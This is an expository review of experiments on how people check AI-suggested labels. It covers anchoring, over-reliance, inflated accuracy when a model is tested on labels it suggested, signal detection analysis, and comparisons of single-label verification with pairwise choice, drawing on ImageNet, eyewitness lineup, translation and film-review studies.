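*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) studied what makes reviewers more or less likely to catch errors. Its 2,784 participants, online workers in the United States, checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which participants marked correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions by hand, imitating mistakes language models had made on similar tables, and experts had already established the right figures.

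Each participant checked ten tables, under conditions that the researchers varied at random:

- the suggestions for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong
- people who rejected a suggestion either had to type in the correct figure or did not
- people either could or could not earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, by finishing among the most accurate 10%

The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

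Three wrong suggestions at the start did not make people noticeably more careful later. The researchers describe no feedback on those tables, so participants probably had to spot the errors themselves to learn that the suggestions were poor. The bonus made no meaningful difference either, perhaps because it was small and few could win it. The task may also have been too difficult for extra effort to help.

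When people had to type a correction for each suggestion they rejected, they rejected fewer suggestions and so accepted more of the wrong ones. Beck and colleagues attribute this to the extra work. Accepting a suggestion finishes the item, while rejecting it means finding the right figure and typing it in, so someone who is unsure has a reason to accept. Similarly, some survey respondents avoid answers that lead to extra questions.

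This did not make the final judgements less accurate. People who had to type corrections also rejected fewer right suggestions and were slightly more accurate (68% versus 66%), though the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and time on the task. Laziness could explain more acceptance, but not necessarily better accuracy. Perhaps some people discovered that the suggestion was right while looking for the correct figure.

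The effect on accuracy depends on the mix of right and wrong suggestions. With four wrong and three right, accuracy could rise only if under-reliance fell by more than four-thirds as much as over-reliance rose. Most suggestions in a real project are right, so the same two changes in reviewers' behaviour would improve accuracy by more. They would also leave more of the model's errors in the data, which is the greater danger if the labels are later used to test the model.

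Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the experiment, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes rejected more suggestions, including some right ones, and were more accurate overall. People who liked AI accepted more errors. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something associated with scepticism may explain the difference. The experiment also favoured sceptics, because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. A participant who rejected all of them would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for one who accepted them all. A general readiness to reject suggestions would be much less useful with a model that is right 90% of the time.

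Participants lacked the knowledge to catch some errors. They caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors when they needed to understand the rules for counting emissions. For one table, the suggestion was right but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of people accepted it. Neither anchoring on the suggestion nor trusting the machine too much explains why people would wrongly reject a correct suggestion.

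Beck and colleagues acknowledge that every group saw suggestions, so their experiment does not show how far the suggestions themselves changed anyone's answer. A hiring experiment did include a group without suggestions. Participants showed little bias when choosing alone but followed severely biased recommendations around 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

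Beck's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), gives an earlier account of the same experiment on people checking labels presented as AI-generated. It covers the same 2,784 participants, so it is not independent confirmation. The dissertation adds that people spent longer on the task when they had to type corrections.

### Agreement, speed and coverage

More recent experiments have examined whether suggestions make annotators' labels too similar. In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had people label social media comments on housing, including how concerned the writer was and what the writer blamed for high prices. The annotators worked alone in the first round and corrected a language model's labels in the second. They agreed much more in the second round, and the distribution of their labels changed significantly.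 The model's own labels showed no similar change between rounds, which suggests that the change was not caused by using different comments in the second round.

Francis and colleagues conclude that the suggestions eroded the annotators' individual perspectives. However, the assisted round came second, so practice could account for some of the increase in agreement. Annotators' labeling can change over the course of a task even without suggestions. In another study in Beck's dissertation, people became slightly less likely to label statements as hateful or offensive as they went on.

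Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo balanced the order of conditions across participants in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, so order is less of a problem in their experiment. Eighteen people marked where events in videos began and ended, and labelled them with terms such as "normal" and "abnormal". The suggestions came from a system based on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. With suggestions, people took 23% less time on average and were more consistent with one another. Their labels matched a human consensus about equally well with and without suggestions, scoring roughly 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match.

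These results are compatible with anchoring. The start of an event is a point in time, so participants can adjust too little from a suggested start, as people do with suggested numbers. If the suggestions were reasonable, this would make participants' answers more alike without necessarily moving them away from the consensus. With only 18 participants, the pilot may also have been too small to detect a modest shift.

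Suggestions probably affected speed differently in this experiment and the one on conversation themes because they saved different amounts of work. Moving a nearly correct boundary is quicker than finding one in a video. A person who must read a quote and consider 20 themes still has to do both when given suggestions, and has to read the suggestions as well.

Suggestions may have a different benefit in tasks where people tend to leave things out, which is more complete coverage. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) tested suggestions for FrameNet, a project that records which situation a word evokes and who or what plays each part in it. The suggestions helped annotators cover more of the material but did not make the work noticeably faster, and the researchers concluded that human judgement was preserved. In *Large Language Models Are Effective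 Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how AI alone, people alone and people with AI annotated events in the news. They too recommend language models as assistants and advise against using them as independent annotators.

### Testing a model on labels it suggested

Developers often measure a model's accuracy against labels that people have reviewed. If the reviewers saw that model's suggestions, the test is partly circular, because any errors they accepted count as right answers.

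Suppose a model labels 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 800 right. Reviewers accept all 800, along with 60% of the 200 wrong labels. The reviewed labels then match the model's on 800 + 120 = 920 reviews, so the model appears to be 92% accurate when its true accuracy is 80%. For any task with two possible labels,

measured accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)o

where a is the model's true accuracy, u is the reviewers' under-reliance and o is their over-reliance. In this example, a is 0.8, u is 0 and o is 0.6. Reviewers who accepted everything would give any model a perfect score.

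The same labels can make a better model look worse. Suppose a second model is right 85% of the time and makes its errors independently of the first. It should match about 748 of the 880 correct reviewed labels and 18 of the 120 wrong ones, for a measured accuracy of 77%. It appears about 15 points worse than the first model, although it is five points better.

Real models do not make independent errors, so the disadvantage is usually smaller. Each of the two parsers that Berzak and colleagues tested gained a little from corrections of the other's output, although the parser that had supplied the suggestions gained more. The language models in the New York experiment also gave similar labels. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against those of unaided annotators. Labels influenced by one language model would therefore probably raise the scores of others too, and a developer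 could overestimate what such models can do in general.

Labels from people who saw no suggestions can have the opposite effect and make a model look much worse than it is. If those people are right 80% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the model will match their labels on only 74% of items with two possible labels. GPT-4's score of 0.47 against unaided annotators may therefore be too low, just as 0.79 may be too high, so the difference between them is not a precise measure of inflation.

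Project leaders cannot assume that the gap will be small for their own task. Pangakis and Wolken (2025), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, compared GPT-4's labels with human ones and found that its performance varied widely between tasks, even within one dataset. They therefore consider human-made test labels essential. If people made those labels by approving GPT-4's answers, the test would miss some of the variation.

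Agreement between reviewers is open to the same objection, because people who start from the same suggestion tend to agree. In the original Penn Treebank experiment, annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech tags when working from scratch and 96.5% when correcting a program's output. The two annotators in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* agreed with each other about as often as with the model whose labels they were correcting. The researchers called this encouraging, but they had given the annotators no definitions of the emotions, so the model's labels were one of the few guides available.

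Circular labels can also affect later models. Beck and colleagues cite research from 2010 in which people labelling from scratch made more random errors, while errors in corrected machine labels were more systematic. A model trained on many examples can often average out random errors, but it is likely to learn a mistake that recurs. If that model then suggests labels for the next dataset, reviewers will see the same mistake again.

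Some researchers keep test labels separate from the model's answers. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), two people coded 200 survey responses without seeing a language model's labels. The category of interest was rare, so the researchers used the model's labels to find extra examples. Because choosing cases this way can itself inflate agreement with the model, they also reported results for 100 responses drawn at random. The model's labels agreed more closely with those of the person who had adapted the coding instructions into its prompt.

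## Why choosing between labels differs from verifying one

Reviewers who see one suggestion keep many labels that they would not have chosen themselves. Showing them a second, conflicting label may help, but the case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. A conflict reveals that at least one output is wrong.
2. A visible alternative weakens the anchor.
3. Reviewers can tell which output is right.
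4. The right answer is usually one of the two.

Any of these can be false even if the others are true. A conflict reveals an error only if each item has just one right label. If one model labels a photograph "dog" and another labels it "ball", both may be right.

Showing people both labels would not reduce anchoring if they favoured the first one they read as strongly as people who saw only that one. This could happen, since Bixter and Luhmann found that the first of two anchors influenced numerical estimates more than the second.

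To test whether reviewers can tell which output is right, a project should compare their accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as always taking the label from the more accurate model. If reviewers do no better than the rule, asking them to choose adds nothing. Choosing also assumes that one of the outputs is right. This must be true when two models disagree and there are only two possible labels. With hundreds of categories, though, both models may miss the right one, and a reviewer who has to pick one of their outputs will be wrong either way.

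### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer can avoid accepting wrong labels by being good at spotting them or by being reluctant to accept anything. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, separates the two. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with a person on a foggy street who hears what might be footsteps. The evidence is usually stronger when somebody is coming, but it varies from one occasion to the next, so the person has to decide how much is enough.

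In label review, the evidence is how well a label seems to fit the item. Suppose this apparent fit follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered at d for right labels, N(d,1), and at 0 for wrong labels, N(0,1). The distance between the means, d, is the reviewer's sensitivity. At d = 0, right and wrong labels look equally good. At d = 1, right labels look better on average, but the curves overlap a lot.

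The reviewer accepts any label whose apparent fit is above a criterion, c. If Φ(x) is the share of the curve N(0,1) that lies below x, then:

- share of right labels accepted = Φ(d − c)
- share of wrong labels accepted = Φ(−c)

The second share is the reviewer's over-reliance, and under-reliance is 1 minus the first.

An experimenter who knows the right answers can calculate d and c from these shares. For example, a reviewer might accept 47 of 60 right labels (78%) and 21 of 60 wrong ones (35%), the numbers in one of Landy's examples. Accepting 35% of wrong labels puts the criterion at 0.39, because 35% of the curve lies above that point. Accepting 78% of right labels then puts d at 0.39 + 0.78 = 1.17.

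Another reviewer with the same sensitivity and a criterion of 1 would accept only 16% of wrong labels but reject 43% of right ones. This reviewer would accept fewer wrong labels without being better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

Anchoring could affect either the criterion or sensitivity. If a suggestion makes its label seem to fit better whether or not the label is correct, the effect is the same as lowering the criterion. If the suggestion stops the reviewer from noticing evidence against the label, it may also reduce sensitivity.

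### What a second label adds

In the simplest case of verification, right and wrong suggestions are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The best criterion is then d/2, halfway between the two means, and the reviewer judges a proportion Φ(d/2) of suggestions correctly. When d = 1, that is 69%.

In pairwise choice, the reviewer picks whichever label seems to fit better. The choice is correct when the right label's fit minus the wrong label's fit is above zero. This difference has a mean of d and a variance of 1 + 1 − 2ρ, or 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two fits. The probability of a correct choice is therefore

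Φ(d / √(2(1 − ρ)))

The table shows the results for d = 1.

| Correlation ρ | How the two fits vary | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | When one label fits better, the other fits worse by the same amount | 69% |
| 0 | The fits vary independently | 76% |
| 0.5 | The fits tend to rise and fall together | 84% |

A positive correlation helps because anything that affects both labels equally cancels out when the reviewer compares them. For example, blur in a photograph may make every label look like a poor fit. That could lead a reviewer who sees one label to reject it wrongly, but it would not affect a choice between two. However, labels whose fits rise and fall together are often similar in meaning and hard to tell apart, so d may also be lower for them.

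When two labels are opposites, how well one fits an item has a correlation of −1 with how well the other fits. In a film review, for example, every complaint makes "negative" fit better and "positive" fit worse. Choosing the better label is therefore the same as asking whether "positive" passes the halfway criterion, which an unbiased verifier would do anyway. Any benefit of choosing between opposite labels must come from something other than the choice itself.

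The formula with ρ = 0 comes from experiments in which people see or hear two stimuli and say which one contained a signal. Landy explains that having two stimuli should increase sensitivity by a factor of √2, because the noise in the two is independent. A labeller looks at only one item, so there is less reason to expect the full gain.

The gain is unreliable even with separate stimuli. In *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008) reanalysed 17 experiments that presented two stimuli one after the other, and ran a new experiment. They found little evidence that the format is unbiased, and their own results did not fit the predicted √2 improvement.

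Some memory experiments come closer to the prediction. In *Executive function and high ambiguity perceptual discrimination contribute to individual differences*, younger adults who had to choose between items in a memory test were right 84% of the time. When they judged items singly, they recognised 80% of those they had seen but also wrongly recognised 35% of those they had not. Those two rates imply a d of about 1.2, which would give 81% correct choices if the fits were independent. But the order of the two tests may have affected the size of the difference.

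### Why reviewers would accept fewer errors anyway

Suggestions in a real project are usually right, and a sensible reviewer takes this into account. In Landy's account, the best criterion depends on how common each case is. For label review, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it is

c = d/2 + ln(share of suggestions that are wrong ÷ share that are right) / d

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a model that is right 90% of the time and a reviewer with d = 1, this gives 0.5 + ln(0.1/0.9), or about −1.7. A label has to look very bad before such a reviewer should reject it. The reviewer will accept over 95% of wrong labels, and with two possible labels the result will be 90.1% accurate, hardly better than accepting everything.

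If a second model, also right 90% of the time, gives the opposite label, exactly one of the two is right. Because the models are equally accurate overall, each is right in half of their conflicts, so the best criterion becomes the neutral one, 0.5.

| | One suggestion, right 90% of the time | Two conflicting labels, each right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Best criterion | −1.7 | 0.5 |
| Wrong labels accepted | over 95% | 31% |
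| Right labels rejected | under 1% | 31% |

The share of wrong labels that the reviewer accepts falls by about two thirds, although the reviewer's sensitivity is the same in both formats and there is no anchoring in either. The fall occurs only because the reviewer responds sensibly to the models' disagreement, but an experimenter could mistake it for evidence that the second label weakened the anchor.

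A fair test of anchoring would make each label equally likely to be right in both formats, and would tell participants so. With two opposite labels, unbiased reviewers should then be equally accurate when verifying and choosing. If people were more accurate when choosing, weaker anchoring would be one possible explanation.

Knowing that the models disagree still helps the reviewer. On the disputed items, a reviewer who saw only the first model's label and kept the criterion at −1.7 would be right 52% of the time, compared with 69% for one who knew about the conflict. But in a task with two possible labels, a reviewer shown one suggestion and a note that another model disagreed would have the same information as one shown both labels side by side.

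If the models are not equally accurate, reviewers have to be better than this to be useful. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time, the other is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The better model is then right in 69% of their conflicts, so always taking its label would be as accurate as asking a reviewer with d = 1 who treats the models as equally accurate. If the reviewer knew which model was better and adjusted their criterion accordingly, accuracy could reach about 74%.

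Disputed items may also be harder than average, because ambiguous text can confuse both people and models. If d fell to 0.5 on these items, a reviewer choosing between two equally accurate models would be right only 60% of the time.

Real reviewers probably don't adjust their criterion so precisely. Landy describes a common finding, called conservatism, that people move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough when one answer is more likely than the other. With the 90%-accurate model, a reviewer who moved only halfway, from 0.5 to −0.6, would accept 73% of wrong labels and reject 5% of right ones. The final labels would be 88% accurate, worse than the model alone. Choosing between labels from two equally accurate models avoids this problem because reviewers don't have to move their criterion.

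The best criterion also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong label did nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the neutral criterion would be best even for a single suggestion from the 90%-accurate model. A project that needs clean test data might therefore want its reviewers to reject more suggestions than would maximise accuracy.

### What eyewitnesses gain from comparing faces

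These calculations treat d as fixed, but seeing an alternative might increase it by showing reviewers what to look for. Eyewitness research offers some evidence for this. Police sometimes show a witness a single suspect and ask whether this is the culprit, which resembles verification. At other times they use a lineup, where the suspect appears among similar-looking people, called fillers, whom the police know to be innocent.

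*Testing encoding specificity and the diagnostic feature-detection theory of eyewitness identification* (Carlson, Hemby and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 19,414 people saw a face and later tried to recognise it, either on its own or in a lineup. They were better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones when they saw a lineup.

Carlson and colleagues tested a theory that explains this by the features the faces share. If a witness remembers a man with a long beard and the police show them one bearded suspect, the beard seems to be evidence of guilt. In a lineup of bearded men, the witness can see that the beard doesn't help, and will pay more attention to features that differ, such as the eyes. A labeller deciding between two breeds of terrier might similarly ignore the coat both breeds share and look at the dog's size.

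A lineup lets the witness compare faces and choose someone other than the suspect. In *Why Are Lineups Better Than Showups?* (2019), Colloff and Wixted isolated the effect of comparison by surrounding the suspect with similar faces that participants could see but not pick. These participants still did better than those who saw the suspect alone, so the benefit came at least partly from comparison. *The number of fillers may not matter* (2022) tested lineups of 3, 6, 9 and 12 faces on 10,433 people and found that even lineups of three had the advantage over a lone suspect, so very few extra faces may be needed.

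Other evidence is less favourable to the theory. *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* compared lineups that show all the faces together with lineups that show them one at a time. If comparison helps, people should recognise the culprit better when they see the faces together, but the experiment found no clear difference in underlying ability. The paper suggests that the greater difficulty of picking from a larger set may have cancelled out a benefit from comparison.

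Eyewitness researchers also count errors in a way that would not suit labelling. In a made-up example from Wixted and Mickes (2018), *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability*, the culprit is absent from the lineup, and 6% of witnesses pick the innocent suspect, 30% pick a filler and 64% pick nobody. The false identification rate is 6%, because the police know that the fillers are innocent and will not prosecute them. In labelling, nobody knows in advance which alternative is wrong, so the full 36% who pick someone would count as errors. Part of the advantage of lineups may therefore disappear when any wrong choice ends up in the data.

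Comparing "positive" with "negative" probably adds little, because reviewers already know the difference. Comparison is more likely to help with unfamiliar categories, and a study of photographs suggests that the format can matter a lot there.

### Validating and choosing labels in ImageNet

Many researchers train and test image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its creators found the photographs by entering each category's name into search engines, so each one came with a proposed label. They then showed online workers a category and a grid of photographs and asked them to select every photograph that contained an object from that category. They kept the photographs that a convincing majority selected.

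ImageNet's workers verified proposed labels, which came from image searches rather than a classifier. They never chose between labels and did not know what the other categories were. A worker who sees a small dog labeled as one terrier breed may well accept the label, unaware that ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, investigated what the workers would have done with other labels. They took 10,000 of the photographs, ten from each category, and collected alternative labels from ten image classifiers, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to EfficientNet-B7 (2019). They used each classifier's top five predictions, added the official ImageNet label and removed duplicates, which left about 14 labels per photograph.

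In the first stage, workers verified each of these labels separately, as the original ImageNet workers had. Nine people saw each grid of 48 photographs. For nearly 40% of photographs, they accepted another label at least as often as the official one, and for more than 70% they accepted another label at least half as often. Several labels could be right if the picture contained several objects, but people often accepted multiple labels, sometimes as many as ten, even when they saw only one object.

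The search engine's results could therefore determine an image's official label. If workers would have accepted "rifle" and "assault rifle" equally readily for the same picture, its label depended on which search had found it.

In the second stage, new workers saw each photograph with its most plausible labels side by side. They selected the labels that applied, at most one per object, and said which one described the main object. As in the first stage, nine people saw each photograph. Tsipras and colleagues left out photographs for which the first stage had produced a clear winner and 150 for which nobody had accepted the official label, leaving 6,761.

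People selected far fewer labels in this format. Tsipras and colleagues conclude that the confusion in the first stage came from the task as well as from the workers' lack of expertise.

The new instructions would have reduced the number of labels even if people had understood the pictures no better. In the first stage, a worker could accept every label for the same dog, but in the second they had to pick one. Tsipras and colleagues counted the labels that at least two people had chosen for the main object. Nine people made one choice each, so at most four labels could get two votes, a limit that didn't exist in the first stage. The researchers had also removed many of the less plausible labels before the second stage.

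Fewer labels are not necessarily more accurate, either. The researchers had no expert answers to check the labels against. Workers in the second stage chose the official label for the main object in only about 80% of photographs, although it was always among the options. Some of those disagreements may have exposed errors in ImageNet, and others may have been mistakes by workers who couldn't tell similar breeds of terrier apart.

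Seeing both labels would also not help a reviewer choose between them when the categories themselves overlap, though it might show that there is a problem. ImageNet has separate categories called "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit", and workers received overlapping Wikipedia links for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer". For the most confusing pairs of categories, even the best classifiers did little better than chance at telling the two apart.

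The photographs also show how the first premise can fail. In the second stage, people found objects from at least two ImageNet categories in 2,156 of the 10,000 pictures. For 650 of those, most people thought the main object was not the one the official label described. Two models that gave different labels for such a picture could both be right. A reviewer would then have to decide which object mattered more, and the project's instructions would have to explain how.

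### Comparing labels or learning the categories

The second stage of the ImageNet study had two separate benefits. It let people compare labels, and it showed them which other categories existed. A person who learns that "assault rifle" is a category will look more closely at every later picture of a rifle, even if they see only one suggested label each time. A project could provide that knowledge once, in its training or guidelines, without changing the review format.

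An experiment could separate the two effects by assigning people at random to four groups:

- one verifies a single label without knowing the other categories
- one studies the full list of categories first, then verifies a single label
- one studies the list and verifies a single label with a competing label visible beside it
- one studies the list and chooses between the two labels

Comparing the first two groups would measure the value of knowing the categories. The third group would show whether seeing a competing label for the particular item helps further, as seeing faces they couldn't select helped Colloff and Wixted's participants. The fourth would show whether having to choose adds anything. All four groups would need the same items and the same information about how often the labels were right.

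Tsipras and colleagues did not design their study to compare the formats in this way, and their results can't show how much each change contributed. Reviewers in most labelling projects already have a list of categories, so seeing two labels would probably help them less than the ImageNet results suggest, and least in a task with only two or three familiar labels.

### Rating one response or comparing two

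To train language models to give better answers, developers often show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, because they assume comparing two responses is easier than rating one at a time.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested the assumption with 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. The study used 720 conversations from a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022, each with two possible responses by a language model. In one task, annotators rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and said which was better and by how much, or that neither was better. Two people judged each conversation, and each of them did both tasks on it at different times.

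Comparing two responses directly did not make annotators agree noticeably more about which was better than rating them separately did. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.40 when annotators compared the responses directly and 0.38 when the researchers worked out each person's preference from their separate ratings.

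The format changed annotators' answers. An annotator's direct preference matched the one implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time, though most of the mismatches involved a tie in one of the tasks. There was also little overlap between the conversations that drew the most disagreement in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks may measure different things. Someone rating a single response may notice that it is unhelpful, while someone comparing two unhelpful responses may choose based on tone.

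Neither task involved a suggested verdict, so the experiment provides no evidence about anchoring. There were also no reference answers, so agreement between annotators doesn't show that they were right. The result is evidence against a general belief that comparison makes judgements more reliable, although the annotators were students with an hour's training and deliberately vague instructions about what "quality" meant.

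*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results from professional translators. The translators judged Japanese translations of 97 passages from English news, videos and social media. Each passage had ten translations, nine from machine translation systems, including the language models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4, and one from a human professional. The translators marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0% to 100%. They saw one, two, three or four translations of a document at once, and some translations appeared twice to check whether they would get the same score again.

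| Translations shown at once | Seconds per passage | Errors marked per passage | Average score | Average gap between two people's scores | Average gap between one person's two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 72.9 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 79.7 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 76.9 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 76.8 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once, which was fastest and brought different people's scores closest together. With two at once, the arrangement most like pairwise choice, translators worked 29% faster than with one, but they marked about a third fewer errors and gave scores almost seven points higher. They were also less consistent with themselves when the same translation came up again.

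The time per marked error was almost the same with two translations (42 seconds) as with one (41 seconds), so most of the saving may have come from marking fewer errors rather than marking each one faster. With three translations, marking did get faster, at 35 seconds per error.

People who saw several translations marked fewer errors, even though each arrangement covered the same translations. It is unclear whether they missed genuine errors or stopped marking trivial ones. A translator who sees the same awkward phrase in two versions may treat it as acceptable because both have it. Discounting shared features in this way seems to help eyewitnesses, but here it could hide a mistake that both systems made.

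The neighbouring translations had little direct influence on scores. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when shown with a stronger one, and its position on the screen made very little difference. This is mildly reassuring for pairwise choice, since a strong pull towards whatever people read first might have given one position an advantage. However, the translators scored each version separately and did not have to reject one to accept the other.

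## How reviewers behave when two models disagree

If seeing an alternative weakens an anchor, people who see two opposite labels should accept fewer wrong labels than people who see one suggestion. In most experiments they do, but they usually also reject more correct labels.

Research on conflicting advice began with human advisers. Sniezek and Buckley studied judges whose advisers could disagree about a question with two possible answers. Some judges chose an answer before hearing the advisers, and others chose afterward. Judges who had to rely almost entirely on their advisers could become overconfident.

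If a judge chooses between two options before hearing from two advisers who disagree, one adviser must agree with the judge's choice. The judge can then treat the conflict as support and keep that answer. A reviewer making a pairwise choice has no first answer to defend, so experiments in which the judge answers first may overstate how well a conflict protects people from bad advice.

A direct test of the two review formats would show one group of reviewers a single label and another group two opposite labels, without asking either group to answer first.

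### Opposing explanations of hotel reviews

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) used a fairly similar design in *Dissenting Explanations*. They had 178 people decide whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and crowd workers who had seen only a hotel's name and website wrote the fakes. The task is hard, and in an earlier study people working alone got at most 62% right.

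The main model was a support vector machine with 87% accuracy overall, and the second was a small neural network with 79% accuracy. The researchers used only reviews on which the two models disagreed. The main model was wrong on 8 of these 20 reviews, so the second model was wrong on the other 12.

An explanation program picked out the words that had most influenced each model. The display highlighted words in orange if they suggested a genuine review and in blue if they suggested a fake. Each of four groups, with about 45 people in each, saw a different display:

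- the main model's answer alone
- the main model's answer, with the words that supported it
- the same answer and words, followed by the second model's opposite answer and the words that supported that
- the main model's answer, with the words for and against it

People who saw the second model's answer agreed with the main model's errors significantly less often than people who saw only the main model's answer and supporting words. They also agreed with those errors less often than people who saw one model's answer with words for and against it. Both groups in this second comparison had evidence on each side, so the result suggests that a second verdict reduces agreement with errors more than contrary evidence alone does. However, the two groups saw different words, and the single model's display still gave only one answer.

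Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues argue that it would have fallen if people had merely become more willing to disagree with the model, but the fall could have been very small. Suppose people became 15 percentage points more likely to reject each answer from the main model, right or wrong. On average, they would lose 1.8 of its 12 right answers and correct 1.2 of its 8 errors. Accuracy would drop by only 3 points, which could easily go undetected with groups of 45 people.

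A general loss of trust is plausible here, because the second model contradicted the main one on all 20 reviews, and the people who saw this reported the least trust in the AI's predictions. In an ordinary project, two models this accurate would agree on most items, and the more accurate one would be right in most of their disagreements. The researchers instead chose reviews on which the two models were more evenly matched.

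Nobody in the experiment saw two labels without highlighted words, so the results cannot separate the effect of a conflicting label from that of the extra highlighting. The highlighting also offered less argument than a debate, in which two advocates argue for opposing answers before a judge.

### Second opinions on film reviews

Lu and colleagues tested bare labels in three experiments with 428, 516 and 336 people. Participants labelled 20 film reviews, 5 of which the model had mislabelled. The control group saw only the model's label. In the first two experiments, everyone else also saw a second opinion, which sometimes agreed with the model. When the two conflicted, participants in effect had to choose between them.

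The second opinions came from crowd workers who had labelled the reviews without seeing the model's answers. From a pool of 34, the researchers picked the three who agreed with the model most often, three who agreed about half the time and the three who agreed least. The researchers report how often each group agreed with the model when it was right and when it was wrong. The other figures in this table follow from those rates.

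| Source of second opinions | Agreement with the model | Accuracy of second opinions | Conflicts per 20 reviews | Conflicts in which the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who agreed most | 77% | 72% | 4.7 | 57% |
| Workers who agreed half the time | 50% | 52% | 10 | 73% |
| Workers who agreed least | 30% | 42% | 14 | 74% |

The workers who agreed least did worse than chance. The model was right in most conflicts with each of the three sets, which limited how much participants could benefit from the second opinions.

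In the first experiment, every group with second opinions accepted fewer of the model's wrong labels (over-reliance) than the control group and rejected more of its correct ones (under-reliance). Both effects were largest with the workers who agreed least. With those who agreed most, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

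In the second experiment, participants read that the second opinion came from either another crowd worker or another AI model, although crowd workers had supplied it in both cases. The stated source made no detectable difference overall. Under-reliance rose in all four groups with second opinions, and over-reliance fell in three of them. Two of the four groups were significantly less accurate than the control group, and none was significantly more accurate.

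These results do not show how people would respond to a real second model. It would probably make errors on different reviews than the crowd workers did, and it might be much more accurate than they were.

### Less trust or better judgement?

People could accept fewer wrong labels because the second opinion helps them recognise errors, or because it makes them trust the model less in general. Lu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that helps separate these explanations. The table converts its estimates for the first experiment into the chance that a typical participant would accept the model's label on a typical review.

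| What the participant saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's label | 87% | 79% |
| A conflicting opinion from a worker who agreed most | 67% | 55% |
| A conflicting opinion from a worker who agreed half the time | 72% | 59% |
| A conflicting opinion from a worker who agreed least | 73% | 49% |

With the first two sets of workers, a conflict reduced acceptance of right labels almost as much as it reduced acceptance of wrong ones. In signal detection terms, people demanded a better fit before accepting the model's label, but their sensitivity stayed at about 0.3. In the last row, sensitivity rises to about 0.6, which might be a real improvement, but the model was wrong on only five reviews, so a few unusual reviews could have produced the rise.

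When the second opinion matched a wrong label, participants were less likely to accept that label than people who saw no second opinion. With the workers who agreed most, the chance of accepting the wrong label fell from 79% to 71%. Participants saw no alternative label in these reviews that could have weakened the anchor. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may use the overall level of disagreement as a rough measure of the model's accuracy and adjust their trust to match. That would explain why reliance fell even when the two opinions matched.

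The participants also spent only about 5 to 8 seconds on each film review, though the reviews were 280 to 300 words long and would take most people more than a minute to read. Someone who has only skimmed the text has little to go on except the opinions on the screen. Lu and colleagues consider this haste typical of paid annotators. If so, the results are realistic for cheap labelling work, but they are weaker evidence about reviewers who go back to the text when they see a conflict.

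### When fewer accepted errors mean better labels

Whether a change in format improves the labels depends on how accurate the first model is. With two possible labels,

accuracy = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o)

where p is the model's accuracy, u is under-reliance and o is over-reliance. The first term covers right suggestions that reviewers accept, and the second covers wrong suggestions that they reject. If a new format lowers over-reliance by F and raises under-reliance by R, accuracy changes by

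(1 − p)F − pR

Accuracy therefore rises only if (1 − p)F > pR, or equivalently F ÷ R > p ÷ (1 − p). If the model is right 75% of the time, over-reliance has to fall by more than three times as much as under-reliance rises. If the model is right 90% of the time, over-reliance has to fall by more than nine times as much.

When the second opinions in the first film-review experiment came from the workers who agreed most with the model, the fall (11.97 percentage points) was only about twice the rise (6.10). The table uses these figures for both models.

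| Model's accuracy | Gain from rejecting more wrong labels | Loss from rejecting more right labels | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.0 points | 4.6 points | −1.6 points |
| 90% | 1.2 points | 5.5 points | −4.3 points |

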